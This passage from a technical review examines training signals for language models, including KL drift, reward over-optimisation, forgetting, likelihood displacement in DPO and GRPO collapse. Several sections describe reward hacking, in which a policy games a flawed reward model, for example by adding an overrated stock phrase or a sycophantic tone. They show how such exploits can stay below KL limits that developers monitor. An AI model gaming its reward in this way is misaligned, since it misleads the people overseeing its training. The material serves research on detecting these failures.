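To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and fitted proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold gain grew almost exactly in line with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) gave an R² of 0.992 and ln M gave 0.990, but √(ln M) fitted better for the larger proxies. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

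These fits are to the size of the best gain, so they are weaker evidence for a rule about the KL at which that gain occurs. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy. PPO needs much more KL than selection for the same gain, so a budget in nats would not carry over to it. There is also no obvious way to measure p for a real dataset. The theory gives developers a reason to allow slightly more drift when they have much more data, but it does not specify how much drift to allow in the first place.

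### Exploits that need little KL

The curves above average over everything that changed during training, but a single exploit can require much less movement from the reference model. Suppose a reward model overrates a stock phrase that appears in 5% of the reference model's responses, and the policy learns to include it every time but otherwise writes as before. Each response that contains the phrase is now 20 times as probable as it was under the reference model, so every response the policy writes has a log-ratio of ln 20. The KL divergence is 3.0 nats per response, or 0.01 per token if responses have 300 tokens. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) includes a proof that implies no policy can always include the phrase at a lower KL divergence.

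The cost rises only with the logarithm of the phrase's rarity:

| Share of answers with the phrase, before → after | KL per response (nats) | KL per token over 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5% → 50% | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| 5% → 100% | 3.0 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% → 100% | 6.9 | 0.023 |
| 0.0001% → 100% | 13.8 | 0.046 |

If the exploit works on only one prompt in ten, the average over all prompts is a tenth of these figures. Every answer to those prompts could receive the undeserved reward while the drift curve stayed well below a limit such as 7.4 nats.

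In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues criticise KL tracking on the same grounds. KL divergence adds up changes in probability regardless of their meaning, so a policy can adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on the total. The phrase example supports this criticism. They list the method as suitable for detecting large, global shifts such as collapse. They also say that severe over-optimisation routinely occurs under strict KL constraints, but the two scaling studies offer less support for this claim. Most of Gao and colleagues' PPO runs had no KL penalty, and in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments the damage grew as the constraint loosened.

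In theory, the KL needed for an exploit can approach zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very high values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reward model overrates one in a million of the starting model's answers by 1,000 points. A policy that writes such answers once in every 1,000 responses gains about one point on average, at a KL of 0.006 nats. Suppose the reward model also overrates one answer in a trillion by a million points. A policy that writes those once in every 10,000 responses gains about 100 points on average, at a lower KL of 0.002 nats.

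If reward errors have an exponential tail, a model can't raise its average reward with almost no KL divergence by occasionally writing a hugely overrated answer. An answer overrated by 1,000 points would have a probability of about e<sup>−1000</sup> under the reference model, so writing it once in every 1,000 responses would raise the average reward by one point but add about one nat of KL divergence. Using rarer and larger errors would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

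If the reward model's errors give proxy reward a heavy tail but gold reward has a light tail, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no drift and no more gold reward than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of gold reward, and gold reward has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty can raise gold reward without limit. But as they acknowledge, the errors don't seem to be independent of gold reward in practice. A reward model that overrates long responses is an obvious example.

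The heavy-tailed theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely grow together. The result cannot occur with a bounded reward, such as the pass-or-fail check in RLVR, although low-KL exploits like the stock phrase still can. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also appeared to have light tails. The highest-scoring text from an adversarial search was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13 nats, for a gain of less than 0.03 points.

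Developers sometimes adjust the KL penalty during training to hold drift near a target. Kwa and colleagues argue from a toy example that, if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a policy at the target can keep raising its reward by making rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its other answers declines. The KL curve would stay flat during this change because the adjusted penalty keeps drift near the target.

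### Large drift without hacking

The calculation for the stock phrase also applies to behaviour that developers want. If they train a model to always use a strict format that it previously produced once in 10,000 answers, and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is 9.2 nats. This is three times the figure for the phrase exploit, even though the model is doing what they asked. Gao and colleagues also note that some changes raise KL without affecting either proxy or gold reward, as might happen if a policy started to prefer one of two synonyms. Longer responses can also raise the total KL.

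Even when the gold gain eventually declines, it rises with KL until the peak. In the example with β = 0.5, the gain is about 1.31 at both 4 and 12 nats. More training would improve the policy at 4 nats and harm the one at 12, but a developer can't tell this from KL without already knowing where the peak is.

### Drift and forgetting

A policy can also lose abilities that its new training did not exercise, even when the reward has no flaw. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, with dozens of settings. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost much less performance on those benchmarks than the supervised models.

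The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task, averaged over the starting model's outputs. The usual drift curve averages over the fine-tuned model's outputs instead. Among the language models, a quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting. The measure is convenient because developers can compute it without knowing which old abilities are at risk.

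For a more thorough test, the researchers used a small network that had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones. They continued training it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing, with about 500 runs and checkpoints per method. These are the shares of variance that quadratic fits explained:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL over the starting network's outputs | 0.96 |
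| KL over the tuned network's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34–0.58 |

The task accepted any even digit as the label for an even number, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When the researchers picked the correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the size of the shift than on the algorithm. Reinforcement learning usually moves a model less because it reweights responses the model already writes, whereas supervised examples may come from any source.

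Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that GRPO causes less forgetting, but they found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence. They trained two small models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle (Countdown). One supervised method used the model's own correct answers, and the other answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. Each cell below gives the KL divergence, in the same direction as in *RL's Razor*, followed by the average drop in score on other tasks in percentage points.

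| Model and training task | Supervised, own answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
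| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In every row, GRPO has both the lowest KL and the smallest drop in score. But between the two supervised methods, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six rows. KL predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. Llama lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown with a KL of 70.6, while Qwen lost 14 points after supervised training on MMLU with a KL of 3.0.

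The correlation across all 18 cells is 0.52 (R² = 0.27). Part of the gap between this R² and 0.71 is statistical, since a quadratic curve can fit data more closely than a straight line, and Chen and colleagues estimated each KL from only 100 examples. Taking logarithms of the KL figures raises the correlation only to 0.62, so the very large values for Countdown are not the main cause.

Study design probably accounts for much of the remaining difference between the results. Shenfeld and colleagues varied learning rates, batch sizes and the number of passes through the data, so many of their runs differed mainly in how strongly the same training had changed the same model. KL and forgetting should rise together across such runs. Chen and colleagues have one run for each combination of model, task and method, so their comparison tests whether KL can explain differences between quite unlike kinds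 of training. Neither result shows that KL would rank arbitrary models by how much they have forgotten, and the 0.96 from the digit network is not a substitute for the weaker figure from language models.

Later tests are also mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared KL and forgetting in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. More KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on another. With only six runs for each combination of model and task, neither result is firm. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found a clear link between drift and forgetting for evolution strategies, which train a model by trying random changes to its weights, but none for GRPO. The GRPO runs had a KL penalty and drifted several orders of magnitude less, so there may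 have been too little drift to show a link.

Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a shift on new-task prompts should disturb old abilities. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for an explanation inside the network by measuring how much fine-tuning degrades circuits of attention heads. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, supervised training on science questions damaged these circuits more than reinforcement learning did, and also caused more forgetting. If circuit damage causes the forgetting, KL would predict forgetting only where KL and circuit damage increase together.

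A KL limit can still be useful against forgetting within one kind of training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned several models on school mathematics problems, with settings ranging from gentle to aggressive. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL grew, though less in larger models, and helpfulness dropped consistently once KL reached about 0.3 nats per token. A limit at that level could have caught the loss of helpfulness in those runs. It would miss the stock-phrase exploit, which had a KL of only 0.01 nats per token.

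## Falling probabilities of preferred and correct answers

KL divergence averages over everything a policy writes. DPO also lets developers track the average log-probabilities of just the preferred and rejected responses in the dataset. Plotting these takes almost no extra computation, because the loss already requires the log-probability of each response. The average for preferred responses often falls while the loss keeps improving, though developers might expect it to rise. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

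### A loss that depends only on the gap

Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, it improves whenever the rejected response loses more log-probability than the preferred one, even if both lose a great deal. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured these average changes:

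| Response | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Preferred | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |
| The model's most likely output | +5.85 |

The log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 14.45. For a single pair with these values and β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.21. The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred response had gained 7.2 and the rejected one had lost 7.2, but in the real run a typical preferred response became about 150,000 times less probable.

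Lowering the rejected response's probability is also the easier way to widen the log-probability gap, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out. Raising the preferred response's probability from 0.5 to 1, the maximum, adds only 0.69 to the gap. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6, and the gap can keep growing because log-probability has no lower limit.

More training does not correct the decline. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium, trained on just 100 pairs from the same dialogues:

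| Passes through the data | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

With this loss, the model made the 100 preferred responses steadily less probable over a thousand passes, which should have been enough to memorise them.

Some decline is expected whenever a policy changes. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that uses the same algebra that applied in the ZAYA1-8B incident. Averaged over text from the reference model, the log-ratio equals −KL(π<sub>0</sub> ‖ π), which is never positive. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble the reference model's own text. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of preferred responses. However, the identity only covers the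 average over all the reference model's text, so the probability of preferred responses can still rise if the probability of other responses falls far enough.

The log-probability of preferred responses sometimes falls during fine-tuning, but the change varies by model and dataset. In Mouiche and Bahi's tests on dialogue data, it fell by 6.24 in Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 picks the preferred answer from those of several models, it rose by 1.13 in LLaMA-7B. A threshold taken from one model or dataset would therefore be of little use for another.

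### The squeezing effect

The loss permits preferred responses to fall but doesn't explain why they do, since each update also pushes them up. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace the fall to the softmax function, which turns a model's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If z<sub>i</sub> is the score of token i, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

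Suppose an update pushes down only the rejected token, r. The gradient of ln p<sub>r</sub> is 1 − p<sub>r</sub> for the token's own score and −p<sub>j</sub> for the score of every other token j. A step of size η therefore lowers z<sub>r</sub> by η(1 − p<sub>r</sub>) and raises each other score by ηp<sub>j</sub>. Tokens that were already likely get the largest increase. With η = 1, a made-up distribution changes like this:

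| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| Preferred | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| Another | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The most likely token gained 0.10 in probability, but the rejected token lost only 0.008. The rest came from the two tokens that the update did not target. Their scores rose, but by less than the most likely token's, so their probabilities fell when the softmax rescaled everything to sum to one.

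The damage is worst when the rejected token is already improbable. If the rejected token had started at 0.36 and the most likely of the other tokens at 0.35, the same step would have raised the preferred token from 0.20 to 0.24. This matters for DPO because people or other models often wrote the responses in its datasets, and the policy may assign them low probability from the start. Ren and Sutherland call the movement of probability toward the leading token the squeezing effect. They prove that the rejected token falls and the leading token rises. The other tokens only tend to fall, and this tendency is stronger when the starting distribution is more peaked.

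The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the preferred token. If both tokens followed the same text and training could change every score freely, the side effects of the two pushes would cancel. The preferred score would rise by η, the rejected score would fall by η and the others would not change, so the preferred token would gain probability. But after the first word where two responses differ, their tokens follow different text, so the pushes act on different distributions and their side effects need not cancel. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that squeezing is more complicated in full responses than in their simplified case.

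To look for it in real models, they trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. For 500 prompts, they tracked the preferred and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences. None of these became more probable during DPO. They then took the model's most probable token at each position, given the preceding words of the preferred response, and added up these tokens' log-probabilities. The total rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs, which shows probability concentrating on the most probable tokens. The total isn't the probability of any text the model would write, because the preceding words always come from the preferred response.

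The same thing happens in much simpler models. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a classifier to favour one of three classes, then to lower the probability of another. The third class also lost probability, although no update had targeted it.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with the standard one. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The remedy was less successful in Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia-410M run, where the log-probability of preferred responses still fell by 12.20, though the drop for unrelated responses shrank from 27.55 to 20.27.

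Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the downward push on a rejected response once its tokens become improbable. In the same set-up, preferred responses then rose by 1.2 to 1.3, unrelated ones fell by only 1.4 to 3.9, and the gap still grew by more than 8. The squeezing account predicts this result, but the result is not decisive evidence for it, because a weaker push on rejected responses would also help preferred responses if they were falling for another reason, such as their similarity to the rejected ones.

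### Pairs that are too similar

Razin and colleagues found displacement even where the cancelling argument predicts none. They trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred and dispreferred responses were each a single token, so both followed the same text. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

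| Model | Preferred, rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |

The cancelling argument fails because a model can't change each token's score independently. A token's score is the inner product of the token's own vector and the hidden embedding, a vector the network computes from the preceding text. To widen the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens' scores, DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. This also changes every other token's score, by an amount that depends on how closely its vector aligns with that direction.

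One dimension is enough to see how training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can produce "Yes". Suppose the vectors are −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The difference between "No" and "Never" is +0.5, which points toward "Yes". A step of size 2 changes the scores by 2 × 0.5 times each vector:

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
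| No | −1 | −1 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Never | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Yes | +1 | +1 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

"No" is now 26 times as probable as "Never", up from 16 times, so the loss has improved, but the most likely answer is now "Yes". Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which directly makes "No" more likely, so the result in a real model depends on which effect is larger. When the preferred and rejected vectors are similar, subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer.

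For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. If **a** is the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the preferred response and **b** is the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\mathbf a\cdot\mathbf b-\lVert\mathbf a\rVert^2$$

The derivation makes the considerable simplification that training can adjust each embedding independently, but its predictions were accurate. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The probability of the preferred responses fell further in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their final embeddings predicted the decline.

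A longer rejected response also tends to raise this score, because nearly all the inner products are positive and a longer response adds more of them. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues therefore used a length-adjusted version to filter data.

Preference datasets contain many pairs of similar responses. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give an example from UltraFeedback in which both responses say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that he is the protagonist. For a Llama 3-8B model, they calculated the gradients of the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities for each pair in the test set. In 71.4% of pairs, the gradients pointed in broadly the same direction, so an update that lowers the probability of the rejected response also tends to lower that of the preferred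 one.

Similarity between different preference pairs can also lower the probabilities of preferred responses. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step on one pair raised the probability of its preferred response, but training on a whole set of related pairs lowered the probabilities of many of their preferred responses. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes a significant part of the decline to a few outlier tokens within a response. A developer who sees a response's total log-probability fall can check whether the median token log-probability has also fallen.

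The squeezing and similarity accounts are compatible. In both, lowering the probability of the rejected response also affects the probability of other text. They differ on which pairs do the most harm, and therefore on how to change the data. The squeezing account suggests sampling responses from the policy, so that the rejected ones are not improbable, while the similarity account suggests removing pairs whose two responses the model barely distinguishes.

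### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 without harm because other spellings of the word replaced it. A fall of similar size in OLMo-1B reversed the answer, because "Yes" replaced "No".

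One experiment tested whether catastrophic displacement could occur in safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of such requests. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred, and if both responses were of the same kind, a reward model chose between them. DPO then trained each model on its own pairs, with refusal as the only goal.

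| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training to prefer one refusal over another lowered the probability of refusals in general and raised the probability of answers that complied. Because each model had written its own responses, the rejected ones were not especially improbable, so squeezing should have been weak, which makes the experiment better evidence for the similarity account.

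Results from filtering the data support the same explanation. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity, DPO raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the rates dropped again when they kept more. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses also prevented this drop, though refusal rates improved less than with filtering.

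The log-probability curve can't distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement, because it records how much probability the preferred responses have lost but not which responses have gained it. The loss can't distinguish them either, since it improves in both cases. Even on held-out pairs, the loss predicts quality poorly. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) ranked training settings by validation loss and by downstream performance for five sizes of Qwen3, and the correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.48 to 0.37.

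Developers can check directly where the lost probability went by sampling fresh responses at several checkpoints. In the refusal experiment, a few hundred responses and a judge would have exposed the problem. Small samples can still miss rare behaviour. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, 100 samples have a 90% chance of containing none. Developers can also rescore a fixed set of alternatives for each prompt, as Ren and Sutherland did, including rephrasings of the preferred response and answers with the opposite meaning. If the rephrasings become more probable while the preferred wording becomes less so, the displacement is probably benign. Rescoring only covers the alternatives that someone thought to include.

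The risk also depends on the task. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability that leaves one may well go to another. This is less likely for a mathematics problem, which has few good answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites this as a reason displacement can be harmful in mathematics and reasoning, where several earlier studies found that DPO tends to lower performance.

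A model can lose ability even when the probability of preferred responses stays steady. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding a supervised loss largely prevented that probability from falling, but the models still got worse at tasks outside the training data.

### When higher likelihood is worse

Developers of some major models have added a supervised loss to keep the preferred responses likely, which would be a simple fix if falling probabilities were always harmful. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether higher likelihood gives better models. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of more than 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and the hinge loss from SLiC, with six strengths of constraint for each. To measure quality,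 they used a reward model to compare the answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models, then converted the difference in scores into a win probability.

Win probability was highest when the average log-probability of preferred responses was in the middle of the range, and a quadratic curve fitted the points with about 25% less error than a straight line. A larger likelihood gap between preferred and rejected responses did not reliably improve results. In DPO and IPO, runs with very large gaps got worse after about 1,000 steps. Combining the highest preferred likelihood with the lowest rejected likelihood did not produce the best result either. Shi and colleagues call this pattern likelihood over-optimisation.

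The proposed explanation is a trade-off between recall and variety. Models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood scored better on two sets of factual questions. Models that gave them a slightly lower likelihood used more varied wording across prompts, which early in training was associated with a higher win probability. Beyond some point, more variety came with worse answers. Adding a supervised loss changed performance only when it changed the likelihood, and it could push the likelihood too high. Answer length did not correlate significantly with the likelihood of preferred responses at either model size, so a chart of length would not have revealed these changes.

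Shi and colleagues tracked the entropy of the ten most probable tokens to find when the decline becomes harmful. In DPO and IPO runs, entropy rose at first, then fell. It did the same in the pet example as probability moved from "dog", the preferred token, to "cat". Entropy rises as probability spreads to alternatives to the preferred wording, and falls later as too much of it concentrates on some of those alternatives. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability.

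The hinge runs deteriorated without this reversal. Their entropy kept rising, but the combined probability of the ten most likely tokens shrank, so sampling picked unlikely tokens more often. Shi and colleagues link this to faults such as switching languages in the middle of an answer. A developer who waited for entropy to fall would have missed the deterioration, so entropy and the top-ten probability need to be tracked together.

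The evidence from Shi and colleagues is too weak to show that these signals are reliable, as they claim. They compared curves from runs whose results they already knew and did not report how often entropy changed direction while a run was still improving. A turning point that coincides with the peak in quality gives no advance warning, and noise would delay its detection. They measured quality with a reward model, and both policies came from the same family. The results are better evidence that a model can improve while the likelihood of preferred answers falls modestly.

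### Likelihood decay in GRPO

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers can also lower the probability of correct answers. GRPO is designed to raise the probability of correct responses within a group of rollouts and lower that of wrong ones, much as DPO does with a pair of responses. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each of a set of mathematics problems. For each problem, they applied one GRPO update, measured the change in the log-probability of the correct responses, and then reset the model.

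Correct responses barely became more likely on some problems and became less likely on others. The researchers call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. Removing the updates on wrong responses often made the gains in likelihood several times larger. The smallest gains came on problems where a wrong response was nearly correct, or had the right answer in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of such a response, including reasoning it shares with the correct ones. Penalising wrong responses is still useful overall, since models trained only on the correct ones scored 1.3% lower on average.

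The effect was far more damaging in Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions with the help of a search engine. A model writes a query, reads the retrieved text, and either searches again or answers. In the run they describe in most detail, training went through three phases:

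| Phase | Likelihood of correct responses | Reward | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about step 60 | Nearly constant | Rising | Stable |
| Steps 60–120 | Slow, steady decline | Rising | Stable |
| After about step 120 | Plunges | Starts to fall, then collapses | Explodes |

Entropy rose slowly at first and surged before the collapse. Response length and the rate of valid searches stayed almost constant. Ren and Sutherland saw the opposite change in entropy in DPO, where probability concentrated on the leading tokens. The likelihood of good answers can therefore fall whether probability spreads out or concentrates.

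Searching makes the problem worse because a wrong response often begins with a good query. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of wrong responses retrieved the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalised those queries along with the wrong answers. The retrieved text also differs from anything the model would write, which lowers the probability of what the model writes next.

Low probabilities then enlarge the updates. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. Wrong responses made of improbable tokens therefore cause larger changes in whatever they share with correct responses, which further lowers the likelihood of the correct responses and makes the next updates larger. When the researchers repeated the single-update test at later checkpoints,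 correct responses lost likelihood on more than half of the questions during steps 120–140.

To test the explanation, they penalised falls in the likelihood of responses that scored at or above their group's average. With a weight of 0.01, the penalty delayed the collapse of a 3-billion-parameter model from about step 200 to about step 220. With a weight of 0.2, training was still stable at step 500. All four models they tried collapsed within 300 steps without the penalty and remained stable with it. This is good evidence that the decline in likelihood contributes to the collapse, but not proof, because the penalty also limits how far the policy can move in general, and that alone might stabilise training.

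### How far the warning extends

In the detailed run, the likelihood curve began to fall about 60 steps before the plunge, while the reward still looked healthy. Deng and colleagues propose using likelihood to detect failure early. The lead time will probably differ in other runs, since the model in the penalty test collapsed near step 200 on a broader set of questions.

The larger problem is that every unmodified run collapsed. Likelihood fell before each of the four collapses, but it might also fall in runs that stay healthy. This can't be checked in the runs that did stay healthy, because their penalty suppressed the decline. The earlier mathematics experiments give some reason to expect false alarms, since correct responses lost likelihood on many individual problems even though GRPO training still improved the models. All the search runs also used Qwen2.5 models on question answering,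 and the researchers note that PPO is comparatively stable in this setting.

Measured declines in log-probability can be misleading. The average log-probability of each batch's correct rollouts may fall because the model has started to solve harder questions, whose answers it writes with less confidence. Longer responses also lower the total log-probability. Rescoring a fixed set of correct responses removes both effects, but those responses may lose probability because the model has found better ones. The single-update test avoids most of these problems because it compares the same responses immediately before and after one training step, though it takes extra computation.

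Other agents have shown different warning signs. In Verma's runs, the number of turns per episode changed about fifteen steps before the reward fell, and Verma suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening once that number exceeds roughly 1.5 times its normal level. The closest equivalent in the search agents, the rate of valid searches, hardly moved. A more convincing test would fix the warning rule in advance and apply it to new runs. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), which studies a different collapse in GRPO-trained agents, did this with its own rule on fourteen further runs. Until likelihood decay is tested in a similar way, with healthy runs included, a decline in likelihood while reward rises justifies saving a checkpoint and examining fresh responses, but not stopping training automatically.

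## Entropy, perplexity and repetition as signs of collapse

In the search agents, entropy surged before training collapsed, whereas in DPO it often began to fall as answers started getting worse. Researchers use "entropy collapse" for a sharp fall to near zero and "entropy explosion" for a sharp rise, but neither term necessarily means that the outputs have broken down. Entropy also falls in most successful runs, so interpreting the curve requires knowing which updates change it.

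### Which updates raise or lower entropy

Whether an update to a token's score raises or lowers entropy depends on how likely the token already was. Suppose a policy gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of 0.80 nats. Changing a single token's score by 0.5 has these effects:

| Token | Entropy if its score rises | Entropy if its score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Likely (0.7) | 0.64 | 0.94 |
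| Rare (0.1) | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the general rule for a small update:

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln p_i,\ \Delta z_i\big)$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability of token i, Δz<sub>i</sub> is the change in its score, and the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. In plain policy-gradient training, Δz<sub>i</sub> is proportional to the token's probability times its advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens the policy already favours also tend to lead to reward, which is normal for a competent model. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on easier problems.

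The rule assumes that each token's score can be adjusted separately, which is not true of a real network. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives a similar result for whole responses. It describes both entropy collapse and explosion as predictable consequences of weighting updates by advantage, and notes that the theory does not directly link entropy changes to performance.

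### The fitted relation between entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues nevertheless found a close empirical relation. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics or code, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. If R is accuracy on validation problems and H is entropy, this formula fitted the runs:

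$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data. With made-up values of 0.2 for a and 0.7 for b, accuracy is 34% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 48% at 0.1 nats. It can't exceed 50%, the value at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy improves by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left.

The formula's forecasts are better evidence than its close fit, which is not surprising for two curves that both change quickly and then flatten. From only the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, the formula predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. GRPO and two other algorithms also gave the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different entropy patterns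 with other models or with data the policy had not generated.

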